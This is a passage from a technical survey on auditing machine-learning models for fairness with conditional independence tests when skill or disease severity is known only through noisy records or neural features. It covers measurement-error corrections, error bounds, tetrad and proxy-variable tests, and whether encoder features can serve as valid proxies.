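In the original hiring table, 80% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 are highly skilled, and the model selects 70% of skilled candidates and 20% of the rest in both groups. Suppose the auditor cannot see skill (U), only a record of it (W) that is right for 90% of candidates. The record's error rate does not depend on a candidate's group, skill or selection.

| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
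|---|---|---|
| Share with a "skilled" record | 74% | 42% |
| Truly skilled, among those with a "skilled" record | 97.3% | 85.7% |
| Selection rate with a "skilled" record | 68.6% | 62.9% |
| Selection rate with an "unskilled" record | 35.4% | 23.4% |

The 68.6% is 0.973 × 0.7 + 0.027 × 0.2. The record is equally accurate for both groups, but group 0 has more unskilled candidates, so a larger share of its "skilled" records are wrong. Errors in the record, rather than the model, therefore create a gap of about 6 points among candidates with a "skilled" record and 12 points among the others.

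If the groups are equally large, the GCM's target is 0.018 instead of zero. With 2,000 candidates, T would be around 3.7, and the test would reject in about 96% of audits. A record that is right 99% of the time would still leave gaps of 0.6 and 1.6 points.

The general reason is visible in the formula for the selection rate at a given value of the proxy,

P(Ŷ = 1 | W = w, A = a) = Σᵤ P(Ŷ = 1 | U = u) × P(U = u | W = w, A = a).

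The first factor is the same for both groups, but the second usually differs because, with an imperfect proxy, knowing a person's group still helps to guess their skill. Blom, Klimovskaia and colleagues (2018) prove a general version in *An Upper Bound for Random Measurement Error in Causal Discovery*. If two variables are dependent and the control contains random error, they can be independent given that control only when separate effects happen to cancel exactly.

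### The linear case

A linear example shows how quickly this becomes a problem. Let the attribute be continuous, such as age, and let

A = 0.6U + noise, Ŷ = 0.6U + noise, W = U + error,

where A, Ŷ and U each have variance 1 and the noise and error terms are independent. Given U, attribute and output are independent. The reliability of a proxy is the share of its variance that comes from the factor it measures. Here it is 0.8, so W has variance 1.25, of which 0.25 is error.

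Once W is known, the variance of U falls from 1 to 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. This leftover variation affects both the attribute and the output, so their covariance given W is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.072. Each has variance 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.2 = 0.712 given W. The partial correlation is therefore 0.072/0.712 ≈ 0.10. *Causal Discovery in the Presence of Measurement Error* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2017) has a formula that gives the same value and shows that the partial correlation rises towards 0.36, the value without any control, as the error grows.

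The next table gives the probability that a nominal 5% test rejects, for proxies of different quality.

| Reliability of W | Partial correlation | Rejections, n = 1,000 | Rejections, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.006 | 5% | 9% |
| 0.95 | 0.027 | 14% | 78% |
| 0.90 | 0.053 | 39% | over 99% |
| 0.80 | 0.101 | 89% | nearly 100% |

With 100 people and a reliability of 0.8, the test would reject only 17% of the time. So two audits of the same model can give different results just because one includes more people, as Blom and colleagues also point out.

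More data makes these rejections more likely, and better regressions cannot prevent them. The regressions in this example are already exactly right, since the true relationships with W are linear. By contrast, the false alarms that He and colleagues traced to regression errors fade as the regressions improve. The test correctly detects that Ŷ and A are dependent given W, but it is a mistake to read that result as a statement about U.

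The same arithmetic applies to a neural representation. If the best prediction of disease severity from an encoder's features explains 80% of the variance in severity, the remaining 20% corresponds to the 0.2 above. Such an encoder is good by most standards, but an audit of 1,000 patients would still very probably reject conditional independence.

### What psychologists found about imperfect controls

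Social scientists have long had this problem, because they control for things like income or intelligence through survey items and test scores. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate it with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Both rise on hot days, and their correlation in a sample of 120 days was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, reduced it only to 0.33. Over 10,000 repetitions, the link between ice cream sales and drowning was still statistically significant 92% of the time after controlling for heat ratings.

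They also calculated false alarm rates for sample sizes and correlations typical of different fields. With 3,000 people and correlations of 0.3, a nominal 5% test gave a false alarm 16% of the time when reliability was 0.8 and 48% of the time when it was 0.4.

In those calculations the predictor of interest was as unreliable as the control, which weakens every association with that predictor. Auditors usually have a more accurate record of sex or age. If the attribute is recorded without error, the same calculation gives about 87% instead of 48%. In the original calculations, false alarms peak at reliabilities between 0.3 and 0.7 and become rare again for very poor measures. When only the control is noisy, the false alarm rate instead keeps rising as the control gets worse.

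Estimating the size of an effect instead of testing for it doesn't avoid the problem. In one example, the true partial correlation was 0.01, but with 100 people and reliabilities of 0.4, the average estimate was 0.22.

### Correcting for a known amount of error

Pearl (2010), in *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference*, describes the problem with a causal diagram. The latent factor connects attribute and output, and the proxy branches off the factor. Because the proxy is not on the path between attribute and output, holding it fixed does not block the connection. Pearl also shows that an analyst who knows the proxy's error rates can recover the relationship that would be found by holding the factor itself fixed.

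The correction requires that the proxy's errors depend only on the factor. For the hiring table, let ε be the probability that a skilled candidate has an "unskilled" record, and δ the probability of the opposite mistake. Within each group, for selected and rejected candidates separately, the true share of skilled candidates is

[(1 − δ) × share with a "skilled" record − δ × share with an "unskilled" record] / (1 − ε − δ).

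In group 0, 26.4% of all candidates have a "skilled" record and are selected, and 13.6% have an "unskilled" record and are selected. With both error rates at 10%, the share who are skilled and selected is (0.9 × 0.264 − 0.1 × 0.136)/0.8 = 0.28. Applying the same formula to all candidates in group 0 shows that 0.40 of them are skilled. The selection rate among skilled candidates is then 0.28/0.40 = 70%, as in the original table, and the rate for group 1 is also 70%.

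In the linear case, the auditor removes the error variance from the variance of the proxy. Without the correction, the covariance left after controlling for W is

Cov(A, Ŷ) − Cov(A, W) × Cov(W, Ŷ) / Var(W) = 0.36 − 0.36/1.25 = 0.072.

Replacing 1.25 with 1.25 − 0.25 = 1 gives exactly zero. By contrast, Pearl shows that in the linear model, no better-scaled guess of U works as a substitute control for W, so turning the proxy into a "denoised" skill score and rerunning the test doesn't solve the problem.

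The audit now depends on knowing the error rate. If the auditor of the hiring model assumes 5% instead of 10%, a gap of 3.3 points in favour of group 1 remains among skilled candidates. Assuming 15% produces a gap of 4.7 points in favour of group 0. The auditor can sometimes use the data to rule out a wrong rate. For example, 16% is impossible because it would imply a negative number of unskilled candidates selected from group 1.

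Researchers usually estimate the error rate with a validation study, which measures the factor accurately for some of the people. Pearl recommends estimating how often the record is right for people of a given skill level, rather than how often a given record is right, because the first rate is more likely to hold in other populations. In the hiring table, for example, the record is right for 90% of skilled candidates in both groups, but a "skilled" record is right 97% of the time in group 1 and 86% in group 0.

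An auditor without a validation study can repeat the analysis under a range of assumed reliabilities. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend doing this with structural equation models, which explicitly include the latent factor and the measurement error. In their personality data, two measures of agreeableness each appeared to predict drug use independently of the other only if both had a reliability of at least about 0.92. The measures' estimated reliabilities were 0.73 and 0.79.

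Blom and colleagues use an upper bound on the error variance in a similar way, and allow a third verdict, "unknown", alongside dependence and independence. If the auditor in the linear example knows only that the error variance is at most 0.30, the corrected covariance could be anywhere from 0.072 down to −0.019. Since this range includes zero, the audit cannot settle the matter. (Their method for finding the bound needs several measurements of the same factor, as do the tests in the next section.)

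Correcting for measurement error also reduces statistical power. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated a control strongly related to both other variables. Detecting a true partial correlation of 0.1 with 80% power took about 800 people when the control was perfectly reliable, 1,600 when its reliability was 0.8, and apparently tens of thousands when it was 0.4.

### Bounds on the error in a fairness metric

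Sometimes an auditor knows roughly how accurate the proxy is but cannot correct for its errors. In *Measuring Model Fairness under Noisy Covariates*, Prost, Awasthi and colleagues (2021) work out how wrong the measured gap can be in this case. In one of their examples, an auditor of a model that flags toxic comments wants to compare comments about different demographic groups within the same topic, but must use a classifier to guess the topic.

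Their metric is conditional statistical parity at one value of a yes-or-no control, such as the gap in selection rates among skilled candidates. The proxy's precision is the share of people with a "skilled" record who are skilled, and its recall is the share of skilled people who have a "skilled" record. If both are at least 1 − γ in each group, the measured gap differs from the true gap by at most 2γ, regardless of how the proxy's errors relate to the model's output.

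With a proxy whose precision and recall are both 0.9, the measured gap can therefore be off by up to 20 points, which Prost and colleagues consider too much for most fairness evaluations. An auditor who measures a gap of 25 points with this proxy can conclude, sampling error aside, that at least 5 points are real. A gap of 6 points could be entirely due to the proxy's errors.

Extra assumptions give better bounds. If the proxy's errors are unrelated to the output among people with the same group and true skill, the bound no longer depends on recall, and the error is at most twice the share of "skilled" records that are wrong in the worse group. The hiring example meets this assumption. Precision in the worse group is 85.7%, so 14.3% of its "skilled" records are wrong and the bound is about 29 points, far above the actual error of 6.

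Errors can also cancel between the groups. Suppose that for every combination of true and recorded skill, the two groups' selection rates differ by the same amount, give or take ε. If precision and recall each differ by at most γ between the groups, the error is at most 2γ + 3ε, even for a poor proxy. In the hiring example ε is zero, so equal precision and recall would have removed the error. But a record that makes the same random mistakes in both groups cannot have equal precision when one group has a larger share of skilled people.

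A final theorem combines these conditions into one bound. It multiplies differences in how the output relates to the proxy's mistakes by the proxy's error terms, so a rough idea of those differences can be enough. Prost and colleagues then simulated proxies with error rates between 5% and 10%. In one series of simulations, with fairly weak limits on how the selection rates could vary, 95% of the errors in the measured gap were below 2 to 3 points, while the guaranteed bound was just under 10. They drew the selection rates at random and tested no real model, so the bounds are more informative than the typical errors.

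### An encoder that is less accurate for one group

So far the record has been equally accurate for everyone. An encoder that is more accurate for one group can create a gap even when the groups are equally skilled. Suppose half the candidates in each group are skilled, the model again selects 70% of skilled candidates and 20% of the rest, and the encoder classifies skill correctly for 95% of group 1 but only 80% of group 0.

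| | Group 1 | Group 0 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, classified as skilled | 67.5% | 60% | +7.5 points |
| Selection rate, classified as unskilled | 22.5% | 30% | −7.5 points |

An auditor who used no controls would correctly find no gap, since the model selects 45% of each group. Random errors at the same rate in both groups would not have caused a gap here either. The GCM would also miss the two gaps because they cancel, but a kernel test or the weighted GCM would detect them in a large enough sample. The auditor might then conclude that the model rewards skill less in group 0, when the encoder actually just recognises skill less well in that group.

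Pearl's correction still works if the auditor uses a separate error rate for each group, which requires a validation study with enough people from both groups. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) offers an alternative for metrics such as equalised odds, where the control is the true label and the recorded label may be wrong more often in one group. The auditor sets a limit on the amount of error and computes how far the metric could move within that limit.

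Group-dependent error can also hide a disparity. Suppose a hospital's model offers extra care to 80% of patients with high medical costs and 10% of the others, regardless of group. An auditor who controls for cost as a proxy for illness finds that the model's output is independent of group. But suppose 90% of the seriously ill in group 1 have high costs, compared with only 60% in group 0. The model then offers care to 73% of the seriously ill in group 1 (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1) and 52% in group 0.

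US health systems used a commercial algorithm that predicted costs to choose patients for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) reports that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. According to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, equally sick patients from racial minorities incur lower costs because unequal access to care makes them less likely to seek treatment. Holding predicted cost fixed would therefore have hidden the disparity. Removing it would have raised the Black share of patients receiving help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

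*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examines another medical case, in which family history of disease is under-reported more in some racial groups than in others. A risk prediction model without race underpredicted risk for Black participants, and a model with race was better calibrated. Among people with the same recorded history, the second model's output depends on race, so a conditional independence test would flag it, but part of that dependence may make up for family history missing from the records.

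Coarse recording, such as noting severity only as mild, moderate or severe, is another kind of error that does not behave like random noise. In simulations for *A Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (2024), standard tests that ignored the rounding gave far too many false alarms, and the rate rose with the sample size and the number of rounded controls. The false alarm rate of a test designed for rounded data stayed close to 5%.

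### An encoder that drops what the model uses

An encoder can be equally accurate for both groups and still leave out a feature that the model uses. Suppose a hiring model adds 0.10 to the score of anyone with a particular professional certificate, and the auditor's encoder doesn't capture certificates. Among candidates with the same encoder features, 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 have the certificate. Group 1 then scores 0.04 higher on average at the same features, although the model doesn't use group membership.

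If the model also subtracts 0.04 from the score of everyone in group 1, the groups' average scores at the same features become equal. The GCM then detects no effect, even though the model penalises group 1 directly, because the omission that produced a false effect in the first case now hides a real one.

For the GCM, the size of this error has an exact formula. Let X be the full input and Z the encoder's features, which are computed from X. Let e(·) be the probability of belonging to group 1 and m(·) the expected output, given either X or Z. Then the average conditional covariance given Z equals the average conditional covariance given X, plus the average of

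[e(X) − e(Z)] × [m(X) − m(Z)].

The first bracket is what the encoder lost about the group, and the second is what it lost about the output. Losing information that matters for only one of them does no harm, but the certificate matters for both.

*Estimating Wage Disparities Using Foundation Models* derives a corresponding formula for the gender pay gap and shows that predicting wages accurately is not enough to remove the bias. A representation can lose a detail that hardly improves the wage predictions but is strongly related to gender. For example, the usual hand-made summaries of a career leave out whether a manager used to be a computer scientist or an engineering technician. Managers with this background earn more than other managers, and 83% of them are men.

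The researchers therefore developed three ways to train the representation further, aimed at reducing the bias and not only at predicting wages accurately. Two of them train it to predict gender as well as wages. In simulations based on real careers, where the true gap was known, all three gave better estimates than training for wage accuracy alone. But features that predict gender well also reduce overlap, and in the real data the researchers had to exclude workers whose careers made their gender almost certain.

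Before any adjustment, women in the survey earned 77.5% of what men earned. The figure was 88.6% with the usual career summaries held fixed, and 90.4%, 90.7% and 93.4% with the three representations. The gap left unexplained by career history thus ranges from 6.6 to 9.6 points, although all three representations summarise the same careers.

Nobody can compute the exact bias from the data, because the formula contains the relationship between the full input and the output that the representation is meant to approximate. *Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) proposes estimating lower and upper bounds on the bias instead. The method covers information that the full input contains but the representation loses. But if the input never recorded the factor, as when no scan shows how much pain a patient is in,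 comparing the representation with the input cannot reveal the error.

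## Can several proxies stand in for a hidden factor, and do neural features qualify?

To correct for a noisy proxy, an auditor has to know how noisy it is, which usually takes a validation study. A second proxy can replace that study. If two assessors rate the same candidates separately, whatever their ratings have in common should come from the candidates and not from either assessor's mistakes.

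In the linear example from the previous section, attribute and output each equal 0.6U plus noise, and the proxy W equals U plus an error with a variance of 0.25. Suppose the auditor also has a proxy V, which equals U plus an unrelated error of the same size. Each proxy has a variance of 1.25, but their covariance is 1, the variance of U, because unrelated errors add nothing to it. The auditor can now remove the effect of U without knowing the error variance:

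cov(A, Ŷ) − cov(A, V) × cov(Ŷ, W) / cov(V, W) = 0.36 − 0.6 × 0.6 / 1 = 0.

With W alone, the covariance left over was 0.072.

### The tetrad equation

The same idea works when the auditor knows none of the coefficients. Let

A = aU + noise, Ŷ = bU + noise, V = cU + error, W = dU + error,

where the noise and error terms are unrelated to each other and to U, and U has variance s. The covariance of any two of these variables is the product of their coefficients and s, so

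cov(A, Ŷ) × cov(V, W) = (a b s)(c d s) = (a c s)(b d s) = cov(A, V) × cov(Ŷ, W).

This is the classical tetrad equation. The remaining pairing, cov(A, W) × cov(Ŷ, V), has the same value, so all three products are 0.36 in the example. *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to the psychologist Charles Spearman. He argued in 1904 that a single general factor explained the correlations between pupils' marks in Classics, French, English and mathematics.

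The equation no longer holds if the model uses the attribute directly. For example, adding 0.1A to the output raises cov(A, Ŷ) to 0.46 and cov(Ŷ, W) to 0.66. The left side is then 0.46, while the right side is 0.6 × 0.66 = 0.396.

But the equation also fails if the proxies' errors are correlated. Suppose the model ignores the attribute and the two errors have a covariance of 0.1. Then cov(V, W) is 1.1, so the left side is 0.36 × 1.1 = 0.396, while the right side is still 0.36. If all the variables are normally distributed, a nominal 5% test of this difference gives a false positive about 30% of the time with 1,000 people and over 99% of the time with 10,000.

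The other pairing doesn't help to find the cause, because a direct effect of the attribute and a shared error both push the first product above the other two, which stay equal to each other. Shared errors can also hide a real effect. If the model subtracted 0.049A from the output, the three products would again be practically equal. How far an auditor can trust the test therefore depends on how strong the reasons are for believing that the errors are unrelated.

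### A version for categories

*Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2016) develops a test for categorical variables that does not assume linear relationships. We can illustrate it by adding a second record of skill to the original hiring table. Like the first, it is right for 90% of candidates, but its mistakes are unrelated to the first record's.

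| Group and first record | Share with a "skilled" second record | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, "skilled" | 87.8% | 68.6% |
| Group 0, "skilled" | 78.6% | 62.9% |
| Group 1, "unskilled" | 34.6% | 35.4% |
| Group 0, "unskilled" | 15.5% | 23.4% |

Holding only the first record fixed produced misleading gaps of 6 and 12 percentage points between the groups. The second record accounts for both gaps. In every row, the selection rate equals 13.75% plus 0.625 times the share of people with a "skilled" second record. The four rows fall on one line because both columns depend only on the share of people in the row who are truly skilled. If the model instead selected 90% of the skilled candidates and 40% of the others in group 0, that group's two rows would lie 20 percentage points above the line.

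Miao and colleagues' test fits this line (or, with more categories, a weighted sum) and rejects if the points lie further from it than chance would explain. The first record must be unrelated to the output once skill and group are known, and the second record's mistakes must be unrelated to the group and to the first record. The second record also needs at least as many categories as there are skill levels, and there must be more rows than categories. Miao and colleagues report false alarm rates near the nominal level in simulations with moderate sample sizes.

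If the second record were a copy of the first, the middle column would be 100%, 100%, 0% and 0%. No line passes through those four points, so the test would reject the null hypothesis even though the model treats equally skilled people alike.

### Bridge functions and completeness

The fitted line assigns each person 0.7625 if their second record is "skilled" and 0.1375 if it is "unskilled". Among truly skilled candidates, this number averages 0.9 × 0.7625 + 0.1 × 0.1375 = 0.70. Among the rest, it averages 0.20. These averages equal the model's selection rates for the two groups. A bridge function converts a proxy into a number whose average matches the average output at every level of the latent factor. The auditor can find it without observing skill.

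If the proxy carries too little information, a bridge function may not exist, or the data may not determine it. If skill had three levels with three different selection rates, a bridge function with only two values usually could not match all three. If the record were right only half the time, the function could not match even two different rates. The completeness condition rules out such cases by requiring any difference in the factor to show up in the proxy. In its usual form, the condition is that a function of the latent factor can average zero at every value of the proxy only if the function is itself zero.

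Weak proxies amplify sampling error even when the condition holds. To find the bridge function in the hiring example, the auditor effectively divides a difference in selection rates by 0.8. If the record were right only 55% of the time, the divisor would be 0.1, which would multiply any sampling error by ten. Jung (2026), in *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding*, describes this kind of inverse problem as ill-posed and hard to solve with high-dimensional proxies.

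### The generalised tetrad constraint

Ying and colleagues use bridge functions to extend the tetrad equation to curved relationships. Their test has three steps.

1. Find a function h such that h(W) has the same average as the output at every value of V.
2. Find a function g such that g(V) has the same average as the output at every value of W.
3. Check whether both functions also match the average output at every value of the attribute:

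E(Ŷ | A) = E(h(W) | A) = E(g(V) | A).

The altered hiring table, in which the model selects 60% of both groups but favours group 0 at each skill level, shows how this can expose a hidden gap. Suppose the groups are equally large and the two records are as accurate as before. Step 1 gives h = 0.819 for a "skilled" record and 0.298 for an "unskilled" one. h then averages 68% in group 1 and 52% in group 0, but the model selects 60% of both. It therefore selects group 1 less often than its skill would predict, and group 0 more often.

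To turn the check into one number, the auditor subtracts h(W) from each person's output, which leaves a residual. For every pair of people, the auditor multiplies together the two residuals and the distance between the two attribute values, then averages over pairs and reverses the sign. In the population, the result is zero if the average residual is the same at every attribute value, and positive otherwise. The test adds the corresponding number for g.

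If both bridge functions are linear, the constraint implies the classical tetrad equation. However, the null hypothesis is broader than the auditor's question. It requires A, Ŷ, V and W to be independent of one another given U, so faulty proxies can cause a rejection.

### Tests with one proxy

An auditor with a continuous attribute, such as age, may need only one proxy. In *Causal Discovery via Conditional Independence Testing with Proxy Variables*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024) divide the attribute into 14 bins and the proxy into 12, then apply Miao and colleagues' idea to the bins. They assume that the proxy is independent of the attribute given the latent factor, that a completeness condition holds, and that the distributions change smoothly with the factor. The smoothness assumption means that fine enough bins behave almost like true categories.

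This approach cannot work for an attribute with two values, because two groups give only two points, and a line passes through any two points whatever the model does. A second proxy solves this by splitting each group into several rows.

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Causal Relationships using Proxy Variables under Unmeasured Confounding*, use kernels to avoid binning. They test whether some function of the proxy can explain how the output's whole distribution varies with the attribute, whereas Ying and colleagues' constraint covers only the average output. In one simulated example, a test based on averages detected a real dependence no more often than chance, while Wu and colleagues' test detected it nearly every time.

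### False alarms and power in simulations

Ying and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets for each setting and compared the classical tetrad test with two versions of their own test. One assumes the bridge functions are straight lines, and the other allows curves. The table gives rejection rates at a nominal 5% level, first with 500 observations and then with 1,000.

| True situation | Classical test | Straight-line bridge | Flexible bridge |
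|---|---|---|---|
| Independent given U, linear | 4.4%, 4.6% | 0.2%, 0.6% | 0.4%, 0.4% |
| Independent given U, slightly curved | 8.5%, 15.5% | 1.8%, 6.3% | 0.5%, 0.4% |
| Independent given U, strongly curved | 85.2%, 99.5% | 75.8%, 99.4% | 0.4%, 0.2% |
| Direct effect of 0.15, linear | 73.4%, 97.6% | 54.6%, 90.6% | 44.8%, 86.5% |
| Direct effect of 0.3, linear | 100%, 100% | 99.9%, 100% | 97.4%, 100% |

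In the curved settings, the variables standing in for the attribute and the output both depend on U². This adds to their covariance, but the proxies are linear in U and do not capture it. In the strongly curved setting, the two sides of the tetrad equation are 0.735 and 0.375, even though the data-generating model contains no direct effect.

Only the flexible version avoids these false alarms. Its false alarm rates are far below 5% because it uses a conservative threshold, which also reduces its power. With 500 observations, it missed the smaller direct effect more than half the time. All of these simulations used proxies with unrelated errors, so they don't show how the tests behave when the errors are related.

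Liu and colleagues report that the binned test had a false alarm rate close to 5% in their simulations. KCI had a considerably higher rate when it controlled for the noisy proxy as if it were the factor. But when Wu and colleagues generated data in a similar way, the binned test also raised too many false alarms. They suggest that the cause was either the finite number of bins or too few observations per bin.

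The choice of test also matters for real data. Ying and colleagues used answers from 3,997 Canadians about whether four dishonest acts can be justified, and none of their tests rejected the hypothesis that a single factor, which they interpret as honesty, explains the correlations. Wu and colleagues used the same survey to test whether attitudes to benefit fraud and fare dodging are independent given honesty, with answers about tax evasion and bribery as proxies. Their tests gave p-values of 0.80 with one proxy and 0.75 with two, while KCI gave 0.000. Nobody knows the true answer, but KCI would probably reject here even if honesty fully explained the association between the two attitudes, because a single survey answer measures honesty with error.

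### Passing the check does not establish independence

The tetrad equation and its generalised form are necessary for conditional independence under their assumptions, but not sufficient. Ying and colleagues give an example in which the attribute has a positive effect on people with above-average U and a negative effect on people with below-average U. The tetrad equation holds however strong this effect is. The generalised form detects the effect, apart from rare coincidences, but other kinds of dependence can satisfy that form too.

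A proxy that is related to the output for reasons other than U can also hide an effect. In a simulated example by Wu and colleagues, the attribute has a direct effect of 1 on the outcome, and the proxy also affects the outcome. Once the proxy's effect exceeds about 0.61, some function of the proxy can fully account for how the outcome varies with the attribute, and the test with one proxy loses most of its power. Adding a second proxy restores that power.

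### Do neural features have separate errors?

All of these tests assume that suitable proxies are available. An auditor may struggle to find two among the 768 numbers in a representation, because the features of one image all depend on the same lighting, posture and exposure. Two features that both respond to severity are likely to share these disturbances. If the shared disturbance has a variance of 0.1 and affects both features equally, it produces the covariance of 0.1 that caused the false alarm above.

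The closest proof concerns proxies inferred from text. In *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data*, Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith (2024) use language models to infer a patient's hidden condition from clinical notes. They prove that two proxies inferred from the same text are not independent given the condition, even when different models infer them. Two separate texts can provide valid proxies if the texts are related only through the condition and recorded background variables.

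They then simulated data in which a treatment had a true effect of 1.3. When the proxies used separate inputs, the estimates were off by 0.004 with one model and 0.043 with two. When both proxies used the same input, the errors grew to 0.130 and 0.107. These are errors in an estimated effect, not false alarm rates, and the simulated "texts" were lists of four numbers. Applying the result to images is an inference, but the proof relies only on both proxies having a common source.

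Running two encoders on one image therefore doesn't solve the problem, and the encoders may also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

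In another experiment, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. The differences between their ratings and a human's had an average correlation of about 0.65 between models, partly because the human's own errors enter every difference. If two encoders' errors had this correlation and a variance of 0.25 each, their covariance would be 0.16, more than enough to cause the earlier false alarm.

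*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three leading language models, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) also reports correlated errors among models, including image classifiers. All three studies measure errors in final answers, so they only indirectly support the same concern about internal features.

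### Links to the attribute and the output

The proxies' errors must also be unrelated to the attribute. If a feature responds to severity and, separately, to the patient's age, older and younger patients with the same severity have different values of that feature. In the linear example, adding 0.1A to both proxies makes the left side of the tetrad equation 0.407 and the right side 0.445. The test then rejects even though the model ignores the attribute, and the direction of the difference wrongly suggests that the model penalises higher values of it. Askari and Golnari's probes decoded sex almost perfectly from X-ray features. It is therefore unsafe to assume that no severity feature changes with sex, although this result doesn't prove that any particular one does.

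A link to the output is just as hard to avoid. The audited model computes its output from the image, so noise in the image affects both the output and the features of any encoder that reads the same image. Training the encoder to predict the audited output strengthens this link, because it favors features that track whatever the model responds to, relevant or not. Chen and colleagues prove a related result, that proxies from text written after the outcome violate the conditions.

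Suppose this link adds 0.1 to the covariance between the output and each proxy. With no direct effect, the right side of the tetrad equation becomes 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, against 0.36 on the left. With a direct effect of about 0.094, the two sides are equal and the test does not detect it. Miao and colleagues' test allows one of the two proxies to be related to the output in this way, but Wu and colleagues' example shows how serious the problem can be when there is no second proxy. At least one proxy, and preferably both, should therefore come from information that the audited model never received.

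### Features without fixed meanings, and factors with many dimensions

A proxy has to measure a particular factor, but individual features have no fixed meaning, since a rotation can mix them without changing the network's output. Suppose one feature equals severity, with variance 1, and another equals body size, with variance 0.5 and no relation to severity, attribute or output. After a 45-degree rotation, both new features contain both factors. Their covariance is (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25, but it would be 0.5 if severity were the only factor they shared. The tetrad equation fails because it requires 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.09 to equal 0.18.

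The hidden factor may also have more dimensions than the proxies measure. Suppose a hiring model legitimately uses both skill and experience, but both proxies measure only skill. If experience is unrelated to skill and adds 0.09 to the covariance between attribute and output, the left side of the tetrad equation is 0.45 and the right side is 0.36. An auditor would then mistake the effect of experience for a direct effect of the attribute.

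According to Wu and colleagues, completeness generally holds only if the proxy has at least as many dimensions as the factor, and their two-proxy test in effect requires a one-dimensional factor. Ying and colleagues leave factors with several dimensions to future work. Disease severity may well have more than one dimension. An auditor could use dozens of features together as one proxy to cover these dimensions, but the bridge function would be much harder to estimate, and the noise from the shared image would remain.

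### Training an encoder to produce proxies

In *Proximal Causal Learning under Unmeasured Confounding*, Tang and Wang (2026) try to learn suitable proxies from data by training three encoders on the same recorded variables. One produces features related to the treatment but not the outcome, another does the reverse, and a third produces features related to both. On a standard benchmark, this reduced the error in estimated individual effects by 18.6% to 23.8% compared with the best competing method.

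Good estimates on a benchmark do not show that the features are valid proxies. Tang and Wang acknowledge that training cannot verify the conditions for a valid proxy, because the latent factor is unobserved, and they leave open when their method recovers valid proxies. A valid proxy for the treatment should be unrelated to the outcome after controlling for the factor and the treatment, but training pushes the features to be unrelated to the outcome without controlling for either. If the factor affects the outcome, this can remove the information about the factor that makes the features useful.

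Jung's method learns a small summary of the available variables that makes the treatment groups comparable, rather than assigning roles to proxies. The experiments include image proxies. The method estimates effects but does not provide a ready-made test for an audit.

### Better pairs of proxies

Separate measurements are more promising than separate networks. A dermatologist might photograph the same skin lesion on three different days. The audited model reads one photograph, and the auditor takes a severity estimate from each of the other two. Lighting and camera angle then vary independently, although a camera that always records dark skin poorly would still affect all three photographs. The lesion must also change little between visits.

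In a hiring audit, the auditor could combine a test score with a rating from someone who has not seen the score, so that a bad exam day does not affect the rating. But the rater may be biased against one group, which would link the rating to the protected attribute, and the test may measure a different skill from the one the rater is judging.

| Pair of proxies | What the errors may share | Basis |
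|---|---|---|
| Two features from one image | Noise in the image, and other factors mixed into both features | Inference from the proof for text by Chen and colleagues |
| Two encoders on one image | Noise in the image, and mistakes common to both networks | The same proof, which covers two models, and indirect evidence from Kim and colleagues |
| Two photographs from different days | Camera faults, skin tone, and the encoder's habits if the auditor uses only one | Inference; separate clinical notes are the closest tested case |
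| Test score and independent rating | Bias against the same group, or a skill that neither measures | Inference |

Proxies from separate sources can still share errors. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with real hospital notes, a patient's radiology and nursing notes sometimes both described another illness, such as lung cancer, missing from the recorded background variables. Using one language model for both notes gave more biased estimates than using two. The researchers suspect that the single model relied too much on its training and gave similar answers whatever the note contained. So it helps to vary both the source and the model.

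### Checking the proxies

The auditor generally cannot test the conditions on the proxies directly, because they involve an unobserved factor. Chen and colleagues propose a warning check based on the odds ratio between two yes-or-no proxies, which is 1 if they are unrelated and grows as they agree more often. A value near 1 suggests that at least one proxy carries no information about the factor, and a very high value suggests that the proxies share errors. In their simulation, proxies drawn from separate inputs had odds ratios between 1.3 and 2. When both proxies came from the same input, the odds ratio was about 8 if two different models produced them and extremely large if one model produced both.

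The analyst has to choose the upper limit, which was 2 in these experiments. That limit would be far too strict for accurate proxies. In the hiring example, two independent records of skill that are each right for 90% of candidates have an odds ratio of about 20, because both are usually correct.

An auditor with more than two proxies can screen them with tetrad tests. *Data-driven Automated Negative Control Estimation (DANCE)* (2022) searches a list of candidates for pairs that pass a tetrad test, and in simulations this gave much more accurate effect estimates than choosing pairs at random. A tetrad test on just four proxies for the same factor involves neither the attribute nor the output, so a rejection points to a fault in the proxies. A pass is weaker evidence that the proxies are sound, because four features from one image that all respond equally to the same noise also satisfy the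 tetrad equation.

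## What have audits of actual models found?

Four audits apply conditional independence tests to real models and data, but only one controls for latent features. That one, a September 2026 study of language models, controls for a neural network's representation of a text. The audits of skin-lesion and emotion classifiers control for the true label, and an audit method for rankings controls for recorded variables. None of the four uses the proxy tests from the previous section.

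### The feature-use method

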